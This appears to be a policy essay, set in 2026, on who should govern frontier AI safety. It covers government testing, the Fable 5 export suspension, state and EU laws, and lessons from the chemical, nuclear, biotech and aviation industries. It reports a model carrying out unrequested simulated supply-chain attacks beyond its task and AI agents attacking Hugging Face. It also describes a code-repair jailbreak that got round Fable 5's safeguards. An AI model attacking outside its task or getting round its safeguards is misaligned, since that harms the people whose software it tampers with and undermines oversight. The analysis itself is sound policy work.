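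Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install, in 29.2% of simulated runs. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Officials can use these rates to compare two models on the same dangerous behaviour, which the companies' own frameworks rarely allow. The rates do not predict how often the public version would attack anyone, because that version has its filters on. The institute could not have delayed the release, whatever it found.

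The institute has also reportedly found several serious weaknesses that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch. This somewhat supports the argument that states should test for weapons risks because they hold secret information. To confirm it, someone would have to give the same model to good private testers and see whether they missed the same weaknesses.

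State testers can miss weaknesses too. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the American government, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent a combined thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of prohibited abilities. Within days of the launch, another company reported a narrower jailbreak, and the American government suspended the model.

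### Access that two parties can withdraw

The British institute needs a developer's consent to test a model, and in 2026 it became clear that the institute may also need the US government's consent. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites De Zoete, who wrote that Anthropic said no organisation outside the United States had the model.

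Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British institute until American officials had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed this to Bloomberg. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, an American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

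If that policy was already in force on 1 September, Anthropic's refusal is weaker evidence of whether companies keep voluntary promises, because the company may have been doing what the US government wanted. But the British institute did test Astra before release, so either the US government finished its own review of Astra first or it did not apply the policy to every model.

There is a reasonable security argument for the American request. A model that can find flaws in software could find them in American government systems, so officials might want a few weeks to repair those systems before anyone abroad has the model. But both countries had backed the testing arrangement at Bletchley, and the United States was now asking companies to delay Britain's tests. The arrangement was too vague to give Britain grounds to complain.

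On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. Britain has no leading developer, and Narayan admitted that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A British law could require developers to submit a model before selling it in Britain. A developer under pressure from Washington might then leave the British market, which is small compared with the American one. The law would also not apply to a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had not offered in Britain.

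### What became of the thresholds

The Seoul ministers had hoped to have threshold proposals ready for the French summit in February 2025. In preparation, the OECD held a public consultation on risk thresholds in the summer of 2024, and that November the British institute co-hosted a conference in California on companies' safety frameworks. But governments did not agree on any thresholds in Paris and did not take up the plan again in New Delhi.

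Companies did a little better than governments, which had jointly produced no capability thresholds by December 2025. By then, nine of the twenty companies that had joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had published some kind of threshold, according to METR's count, though many were vague.

A common threshold is harder to set than a company's own, such as the 40% limit in the earlier example about pathogens. Governments would have to agree on the task, the kind of volunteer and the figure. A country that screens every order for synthetic DNA might accept 40%, because an attacker there would still struggle to get the materials, while a country without screening might want 15%. The best evidence for either figure could be classified. These difficulties would explain a late or partial proposal better than they explain why the leaders dropped the subject from their texts.

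Britain is now trying something similar at the G20. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that he wanted leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in Manchester a year later. The British institute is to publish draft international standards before this year's G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. If those standards contain thresholds and leaders adopt them in Manchester, the thresholds will come nearly three years after the date the Seoul ministers had in mind.

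The four principles that Burnham has announced do not include a risk threshold, which would specify how far wrong an AI system must go before someone has to step in. The principles are that people can tell when a system is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check developers' work, and that the public benefits. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported that the institute had warned Burnham in a letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace.

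### How company frameworks became law

Some governments have gone further in their own laws than they did at the summits. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all made parts of the voluntary safety framework legally binding.

The numbers in these laws determine which models are covered and what counts as a catastrophe, but none is a risk threshold in the Seoul sense. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer still has to decide how likely such an incident must be before it holds a model back.

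Under the AI Act, developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, academics and civil society. A company that signs the code writes a safety framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk and gives it to the European Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still show by other means that they comply with the Act.

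Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. A public authority therefore makes the final decision, at least for sales in Europe, even though the developer drafts the criteria.

California's law has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it, report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The state attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, so breaking a promise like those made in Seoul can now bring a legal penalty. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same approach but allows only 72 hours for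 incident reports.

| Law | Who writes the risk threshold | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and code of practice** | The developer, in a framework it gives to the AI Office | The AI Office, with outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
| **California, SB 53** | The developer, in a published framework | The attorney general; the state's emergency office receives incident reports | $1 million per violation |
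| **New York, RAISE Act** | The developer, in a published framework | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. In California, an official may learn that a developer skipped a test only if an employee reports it or an accident leads to an investigation. An auditor with access to the records could find out without either. The auditor still judges the developer against the developer's own framework.

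The size of the fines also matters. Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $47 billion a year by June 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fable 5 et Mythos 5 suspendus* (2026). For a developer with that revenue, a $1 million fine would equal about 11 minutes' revenue, while the European maximum would be $1.41 billion, or 11 days' revenue.

Suppose the company's framework calls for six weeks of biological testing, and skipping the test would bring in an extra $500 million. The Californian fine could not deter the company, even if the state detected every skipped test. The European fine of $1.41 billion would deter it if the chance of detection were above about 35%, since 35% of that fine is roughly $500 million. The Californian law relies more on publicity, and on the possibility that a proven breach would help victims who sued.

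These laws can also penalise companies for making precise promises. In California, a company that has promised to hold back any model scoring above 40% breaks the law if it releases one at 45%, while a company that has promised only to "consider appropriate measures" can release the same model without a breach. Californian developers may also change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and justify it. This gives companies a reason to publish longer frameworks with looser promises, which is roughly what several of them did in 2026. A regulator could prevent this by rejecting frameworks that are too vague to test. The AI Office is better placed to do so than a state attorney general, who mostly acts after a breach.

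### Britain and the US Congress

Britain started the summit series, but it still has no law on frontier AI. Labour promised one before the 2024 election. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress on the law under Burnham by September 2026, and his government had rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI models.

A Labour MP, Alex Sobel, has introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which would define a superintelligent system as one able to damage national security by bypassing or disabling human authorities. It would also let the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" of such a system. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November, but it had no government support, and bills from individual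 MPs rarely become law without that.

The government prefers to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, which would make operators of essential services such as hospitals and power companies report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October, Narayan said the amendments would deal with loss-of-control risks and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on AI developers. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported her warning that even the reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an attack. A victim such as a hospital can report that an AI agent broke into its systems, but only the developer knows how the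 agent behaved in testing.

Burnham's announcements at the end of November did not change this. He created a cabinet committee on AI and referred to another £500 million for testing frontier models, cyber defence and the protection of public services. He asked companies to be transparent and to work with the institute, but did not announce a frontier AI bill.

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, members of the US Congress from opposing parties, published a 269-page draft bill in June 2026 that would be stricter than any state law. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Fines would reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also give the federal testing centre a legal basis and $300 million over three years, ten times its present funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption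 Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

If the fine were charged daily, the developer that skipped six weeks of testing would owe up to $42 million for those 42 days instead of $1 million. That is still far less than the $500 million it stood to gain, but the fine would keep growing until the breach ended.

In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build models. Both the freeze and the new federal duties would then expire unless Congress renewed them. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. The companies would get one rulebook instead of several. The risk for the public is that Congress could drop the audits during negotiations and so replace working state laws with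 weaker federal ones.

The sponsors later split the draft into eleven bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (1 December 2026) that voters seemed to want action on AI but that the form this would take was not yet clear. They thought the states might move faster.

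The president's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, had 120 days from October to make recommendations, according to TechRadar's *Yes, we will make that change*. So in early December 2026, no federal law required frontier developers to test models for catastrophic risks or publish a safety framework.

### The directive of June 2026

The American government has shown that it can act much faster without such a law. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using that model or the more powerful Mythos 5 without an export licence. The rule applied both inside and outside the United States, and Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Associated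 Press' *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

The trigger was a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The government said a trusted partner had found it, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The technique reportedly involved asking the model to analyse code and fix the flaws in it, a request an ordinary programmer might also make.

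One argument for the directive is that officials should stop the danger first and examine the evidence afterwards. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026), an export lawyer, explains that export controls have always covered software and technical knowledge as well as goods. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. If officials thought a jailbreak might give foreign attackers powerful hacking tools, a quick and sweeping suspension was the cautious choice, because a mistaken suspension costs money but a stolen ability to attack hospitals may be impossible to take back.

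Anthropic objected to the standard of proof. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had uncovered a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company suspected that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak was enough to suspend a model, frontier developers could release nothing new.

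Anthropic had a lot to lose, which gave it a strong reason to downplay the flaw. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell which of them was right.

The choice of an export law also makes the government's aim unclear. The directive applied only to foreigners, and Americans lost access to Fable 5 because of a technical limitation at Anthropic. If the model was too dangerous for the public, the directive should have kept it from American criminals too. If the aim was to keep a valuable tool from foreign rivals, the directive was more a trade measure than a safety measure.

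The controls ended on 30 June. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that his officials had evaluated the models' current "diversion risks", meaning the risks of the models reaching the wrong users, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Fable 5 became publicly available again, but only vetted American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026). Such approval resembles a licence to release a model, which Congress has never created. Neither side explained what had changed technically, so other developers could not learn from the case how to avoid the same controls.

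Unclear criteria also invite suspicion about motives. In March the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation it normally keeps for companies linked to foreign adversaries, and a judge later paused the label. Some people could therefore see the June directive as another move against a company the administration disliked. However, OpenAI soon received a similar request, which is evidence against that reading. OpenAI initially limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, but warned that such oversight should not become the long-term default.

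Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* asked whether the suspension had set a precedent. A later administration could use the same power against a model that lies to its users or a company that had criticised the president, in either case citing national security without giving details. Courts tend to defer to the government on such matters.

A published threshold would have made the dispute easier to settle. After Seoul, governments could have agreed on a set of simulated cyberattacks and the maximum share of them that a model with its safeguards on could help a user complete. The Commerce Department and Anthropic could then have run the same test on Fable 5, with and without the jailbreak, and on the rival models that Anthropic said were just as capable.

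## What self-regulation achieved in other dangerous industries

AI companies have been making joint safety promises only since 2023, so it is too early to tell whether they have prevented any harm. Other industries have much longer records. Chemical companies and nuclear operators each wrote their own safety rules after a notorious accident, while biologists drafted rules for genetic engineering before anything had gone wrong. In civil aviation, governments wrote the rules with advice from industry.

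### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little for its reputation on its own.

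The industry's American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to join. Its codes listed over 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by saving office paper or by phasing out a toxic solvent. Each chief executive sent the association a signed self-assessment every year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that ignored the codes but had never done so.

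Researchers could test the programme because American law made larger factories report their toxic releases, whether or not they were members. King and Lenox used reports from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each facility's emissions were above or below that figure.

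The companies that joined were dirtier than their peers, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. This difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported more honestly. There is therefore stronger evidence that membership failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement down.

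The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so the programme would have looked like a success without non-members for comparison. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) gives a 6% cut in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 but no figure for non-members, so readers can't make that comparison.

Companies also choose whether to join, and if those with the most difficult pollution problems are the keenest, the programme will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by using factors that might push a company to join without directly changing pollution at the plant studied. For example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, but would not by itself clean up Dow's plant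 in Louisiana.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting pollution by 4% a year, so this increase was equivalent to losing more than three years of progress. In an earlier version with a smaller sample, they had found no average reduction in pollution relative to output, and an increase of 7–9% in only some of their tests. The evidence that membership did not reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it increased pollution.

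Membership could make a company perform worse if it shields the company from outside pressure. King and Lenox suggest that outsiders who cannot see how a factory performs may take membership as a sign of good behaviour and stop pressing for improvements.

The results for accidents were better. The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A different method put the figure at 0.66. Results for accidents and pollution may differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, so members gain from each other's advice on preventing one, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. An AI developer similarly has more self-interest in stopping a model from deleting customers' files than in stopping it from helping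 a stranger make a pathogen.

### What outside certification changed

The association announced major reforms in 2002 and required outside certification from 2005. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. He also thought successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

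Later studies are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

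The certifiers check that a company has a system for setting goals and pursuing them, but they do not hold it to any level of emissions, according to an early draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). The auditors in the White House accord have a similarly limited task. Such audits can still be useful. Two of the more careful studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, found that certified facilities cut their pollution more than others did.

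The chemical industry created Responsible Care partly in anticipation of stricter regulation, but by 2002 laws covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. The American Chemistry Council still presents the programme as a reason for less regulation, and has said that it eliminates the need for "unnecessary and duplicative regulatory burden". In 2025 the council cited Responsible Care while asking the US Environmental Protection Agency to revisit a rule on preventing chemical accidents, according to Indian Chemical News' *ACC welcomes regulatory action to get chemical safety program back on track* (2025).

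### Nuclear operators inspecting each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. One careless nuclear operator could ruin the rest, as the title of the best-known study of the aftermath, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, conveys. Later that year the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

American nuclear operators had no effective way of policing each other until after the meltdown, as Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Shared financial risk had not been enough to make them create one earlier. A 1975 law required them to share the cost of a very large accident, and private insurers already covered their liability to the public. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the lessons people draw from the nuclear case.

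INPO describes its own methods in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. The system has several layers:

1. INPO writes standards with the operators' help, and these often go beyond federal requirements.
2. Its staff and engineers from other companies inspect each plant and give it an overall score.
3. If a company does not fix a problem, INPO's chief executive takes it up with the company's chief executive, then with its board. INPO can finally suspend the company's membership.
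4. INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own. They affect what a company pays, and a company outside INPO cannot buy a policy.
5. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, carries out its own inspections and can revoke a licence.

In the nuclear industry, self-regulation and government regulation reinforce each other. King and Lenox report that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) twice shared its assessment of a plant with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. According to Trout, INPO once used the NRC in this way to get a plant owner's senior executives removed. In 2010, when a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore oil after the Deepwater Horizon spill, the commission's co-chairman said the body would be in addition to strong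 federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

American reactors have improved a great deal since 1979. Each year in the 1980s, a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically about seven times. In World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, the head of INPO at the time said those figures had become 91% and zero. INPO now puts the median for a similar measure of output above 93%. It also admits setbacks, including a rise in emergency shutdowns in late 2023 and early 2024.

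These figures cannot show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every American operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the same accident. Operators also had a commercial reason to improve, because they earn more when their reactors run without interruption.

Meltdowns are too rare to settle the question. Roughly 100 American reactors have run for about 45 years, or 4,500 reactor-years, without another one. Even if the true risk were one meltdown in every 3,000 reactor-years, the chance of such a clean record would be about one in five. There have also been near misses. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid, despite years of inspections by both INPO and the NRC.

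INPO keeps its plant reports confidential to encourage staff to speak frankly to inspectors, so the public cannot check its scores. A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to keep secrets. According to Trout, damaging information began to come out when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and other plant owners then pressed the two sides to settle.

### Asilomar, where a funder adopted scientists' rules

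In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The precautions ranged from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms, and included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

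The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of such research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. Biologists had a strong reason to comply because the NIH could withdraw their grants. It did so after Martin Cline, a researcher in California, tried gene therapy on patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval. But companies that used their own money had no NIH grants to lose, and they followed the guidelines voluntarily.

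The scientists also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the main agenda, and few people outside science had a say. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard, soon imposed its own temporary ban on the riskier experiments and then adopted binding local rules. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research. The early rules may have prevented a disaster, but it's also possible that one was never likely, since the NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years as the risks came to look smaller.

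### Civil aviation, where states write the standards

Governments signed the Chicago Convention on civil aviation in 1944 and created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. Technical panels work on safety standards with advice from airlines, manufacturers and pilots, and ICAO's council of states then adopts them. A state that departs from a standard must tell the others. National authorities approve aircraft and license airlines, and ICAO audits those authorities.

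ICAO cannot fine anyone, but states can restrict or ban foreign airlines. The United States restricts flights by airlines from countries whose safety oversight it considers inadequate, and the European Union publishes a list of airlines it has banned. A government that neglects ICAO's standards therefore risks its airlines losing valuable routes.

Flying has become far safer since 1944, though better engines, navigation and training would have helped under almost any system of rules. Regulators still depended on companies, even though states led the system. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The American regulator had delegated much of the aircraft's approval to Boeing employees and had not fully understood the software involved in both crashes. Passengers in China benefited from having a second authority willing to act on its own, which grounded the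 aircraft two days before the United States did.

| | Responsible Care | INPO | Asilomar | Civil aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Convening** | Trade association | Nuclear operators | Scientists | States |
| **Writing the rule** | Trade association | INPO, with operators | Scientists, then the NIH | States, with industry advice |
| **Testing** | Each company | INPO staff and visiting engineers; the NRC | Researchers and their institutions | Manufacturers and national authorities |
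| **Checking compliance** | Each company; outside auditors from 2005 | INPO and the NRC | Committees at research institutions, and the NIH | National authorities; ICAO checks the authorities |
| **Enforcing** | Threat of expulsion | Peers, the insurer and the NRC | The NIH, through grants | National authorities; other states, by refusing flights |
| **Main reason to comply** | Reputation | Reputation, insurance and the licence | Research money | Access to routes |

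### Where the comparison with frontier AI fails

Some researchers see nuclear power as the best model for AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls it the most direct parallel for catastrophic risk, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds considerable optimism among those who want to borrow its domestic safety rules. Both industries have few companies (the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has only 22 members), and in both, one accident could ruin the whole industry's reputation.

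But most American nuclear operators sold electricity in their own areas at prices set by regulators, so when INPO began they lost little by letting a neighbour's engineers into their plants. An AI developer that let in a rival's engineers could reveal the training methods that keep it ahead. Competition law is another obstacle. Trout proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer the developers own jointly, which could then police safety with official approval. But he estimates that commercial insurance could cover only about $20 billion, far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei has warned of.

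AI also changes much faster. A nuclear reactor keeps the same basic design for decades, so inspectors can learn its weaknesses and check later whether the operator has fixed them. A new aviation standard often takes about two years to adopt, and a frontier model may be obsolete before then. The pause before Asilomar lasted only months, and it came years before the first commercial product. AI developers would have to pause with customers waiting and investors expecting a return.

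AI safety is also harder to measure. Chemical companies report pounds of each substance, and nuclear operators count emergency shutdowns. AI developers do not agree on which tests predict real harm or what score is safe. A law could at least require all developers to report the same tests and incidents, whether or not they had signed a voluntary commitment. Researchers could then compare signatories with other developers, as King and Lenox did with chemical companies. However, with a few dozen developers instead of 1,500 firms, they could detect only large differences.

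Rival states have cooperated on the safety of civil aircraft and nuclear reactors. The Soviet Union joined ICAO in 1970, during the Cold War, and INPO runs a regional centre of the World Association of Nuclear Operators that has two Chinese companies among its members. These countries could share advice on preventing crashes and meltdowns without giving away much military advantage. But a frontier AI model that helps a hospital find flaws in its software can also help an intelligence agency break into a foreign ministry's systems. A government may therefore want to keep foreign inspectors away from its most capable models, as the White House did in 2026 even with its ally Britain.

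## What company leaders, officials and the public say about who should lead

In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies repeatedly asked governments to set safety rules. The American government, which has more power over those companies than any other, declined much of that role. Speeches are good evidence of the positions the speakers wanted to be known for on a particular day and before a particular audience, but a company's actions while a legislature was considering a bill are better evidence of what it would accept.

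### What company leaders ask for

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to the G7 leaders in Évian on 17 June 2026. According to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), he said governments should not leave AI safety to technology companies. He wanted an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give countries a place to cooperate. Of the five jobs, this forum would cover convening and some of the writing and testing, but not enforcement. SiliconANGLE (2026) called enforcement the open question, because inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant much more easily than a model in training.

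Altman spoke five days after the Commerce Department issued its directive against Anthropic. Macron warned at the same summit that American AI firms could lose value if they abruptly cut off access. OpenAI has customers worldwide, so it would do better under common testing standards than under sudden national orders, whatever Altman thinks about safety.

Dario Amodei asked for a stronger authority the same month. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wanted outsiders to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could then block or withdraw a dangerous model, as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would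 accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

OpenAI moved closer to this position on 9 September, when it asked Congress to pass mandatory national AI safety rules before adjourning. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, its chief lobbyist, conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing risks. He wanted common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting, but only for the handful of companies with the most capable models. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* noted that the European Union had just agreed to weaken similar requirements. OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation in Washington, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face less than two months earlier.

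Three days after Lehane's article, Amodei published his plan for slowing development. Amodei gives a different group the lead at each of its three steps:

1. Each company admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic promised to start at once, and Amodei wants governments to require the same of its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law stands in their way.
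3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Amodei wants companies to work on voluntary standards in parallel with legislation, according to quotes in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, so they would begin before any law existed. He does not think those standards are enough. In his November essay, quoted by Zvi, he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

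Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* reports that he also wanted common tests, a way for states to verify each other's commitments, and a system for notifying countries of incidents.

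Yoshua Bengio told the same meeting that governments should not accept the companies' claim to be "trapped in a race", because the companies' own choices had created the race (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). Altman partly agreed, saying that OpenAI was not locked into a race and that companies had slowed down on their own before. Amodei promised to "slow down as much as necessary" (Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026*, 2026).

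These assurances are in some tension with the request for rules, because a company that can always slow down enough by itself needs a law less. The two are consistent if a company can manage only short delays alone.

Not every executive wants new rules. Zuckerberg thinks developers already have good reasons to be careful. Fladgate reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposes new AI regulation and considers warnings about human extinction unscientific, though Huang also said that a laboratory that cannot contain its experiments should shut down. Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading developers and would probably sell fewer if they slowed down. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told the Security Council that the world needs open-source AI to defend itself. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable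 American tools had more restrictions.

### Washington declines the role

The day before Altman and Amodei spoke, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He wanted to encourage AI and keep America's lead over China, and said the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely. This was consistent with Vice-President Vance's position in Paris in February 2025, when he put growth first.

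Michael Kratsios then gave the American reply in the Security Council. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that a "global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future. He said sovereign nations, responsible companies and free people would. He also said that the American people's representatives would regulate on their behalf. However, Congress had not yet passed a frontier AI law, and the accord that Trump signed with companies six days later was voluntary.

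After a similar exchange in September 2025, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said that regulation would stay with sovereign states and that the UN would provide places for them to cooperate (NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). Altman's forum would not regulate either. The administration's objection still has some basis, because a testing standard that most large countries recognised could become hard for an American developer to ignore.

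Kratsios had made the same point in New Delhi during a session on American AI exports, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. Commercial interest may matter too, because exporters have little reason to welcome foreign inspections of their products.

| What the executives asked of governments in September 2026 | The American response | Responses elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
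| Common international standards for testing | Kratsios rejected new global governance structures | Britain wants a single set through the G20 |
| A way for states to verify each other's commitments | No public offer | The Paris Call signatories back independent evaluation, but not inspections between states |
| Warnings about serious incidents | A channel with China | The Paris Call signatories promised better alerts |
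| Mandatory national rules | No federal law; a voluntary accord | The EU enforces its AI Act |

The administration has kept its own power over AI companies. In June it suspended Fable 5 without publishing its evidence. It seems to want to intervene case by case, without writing rules jointly with other governments or committing to a published standard. Companies that ask for predictable rules have good reason to dislike this approach, and so do foreign governments whose hospitals and ministries depend on American models.

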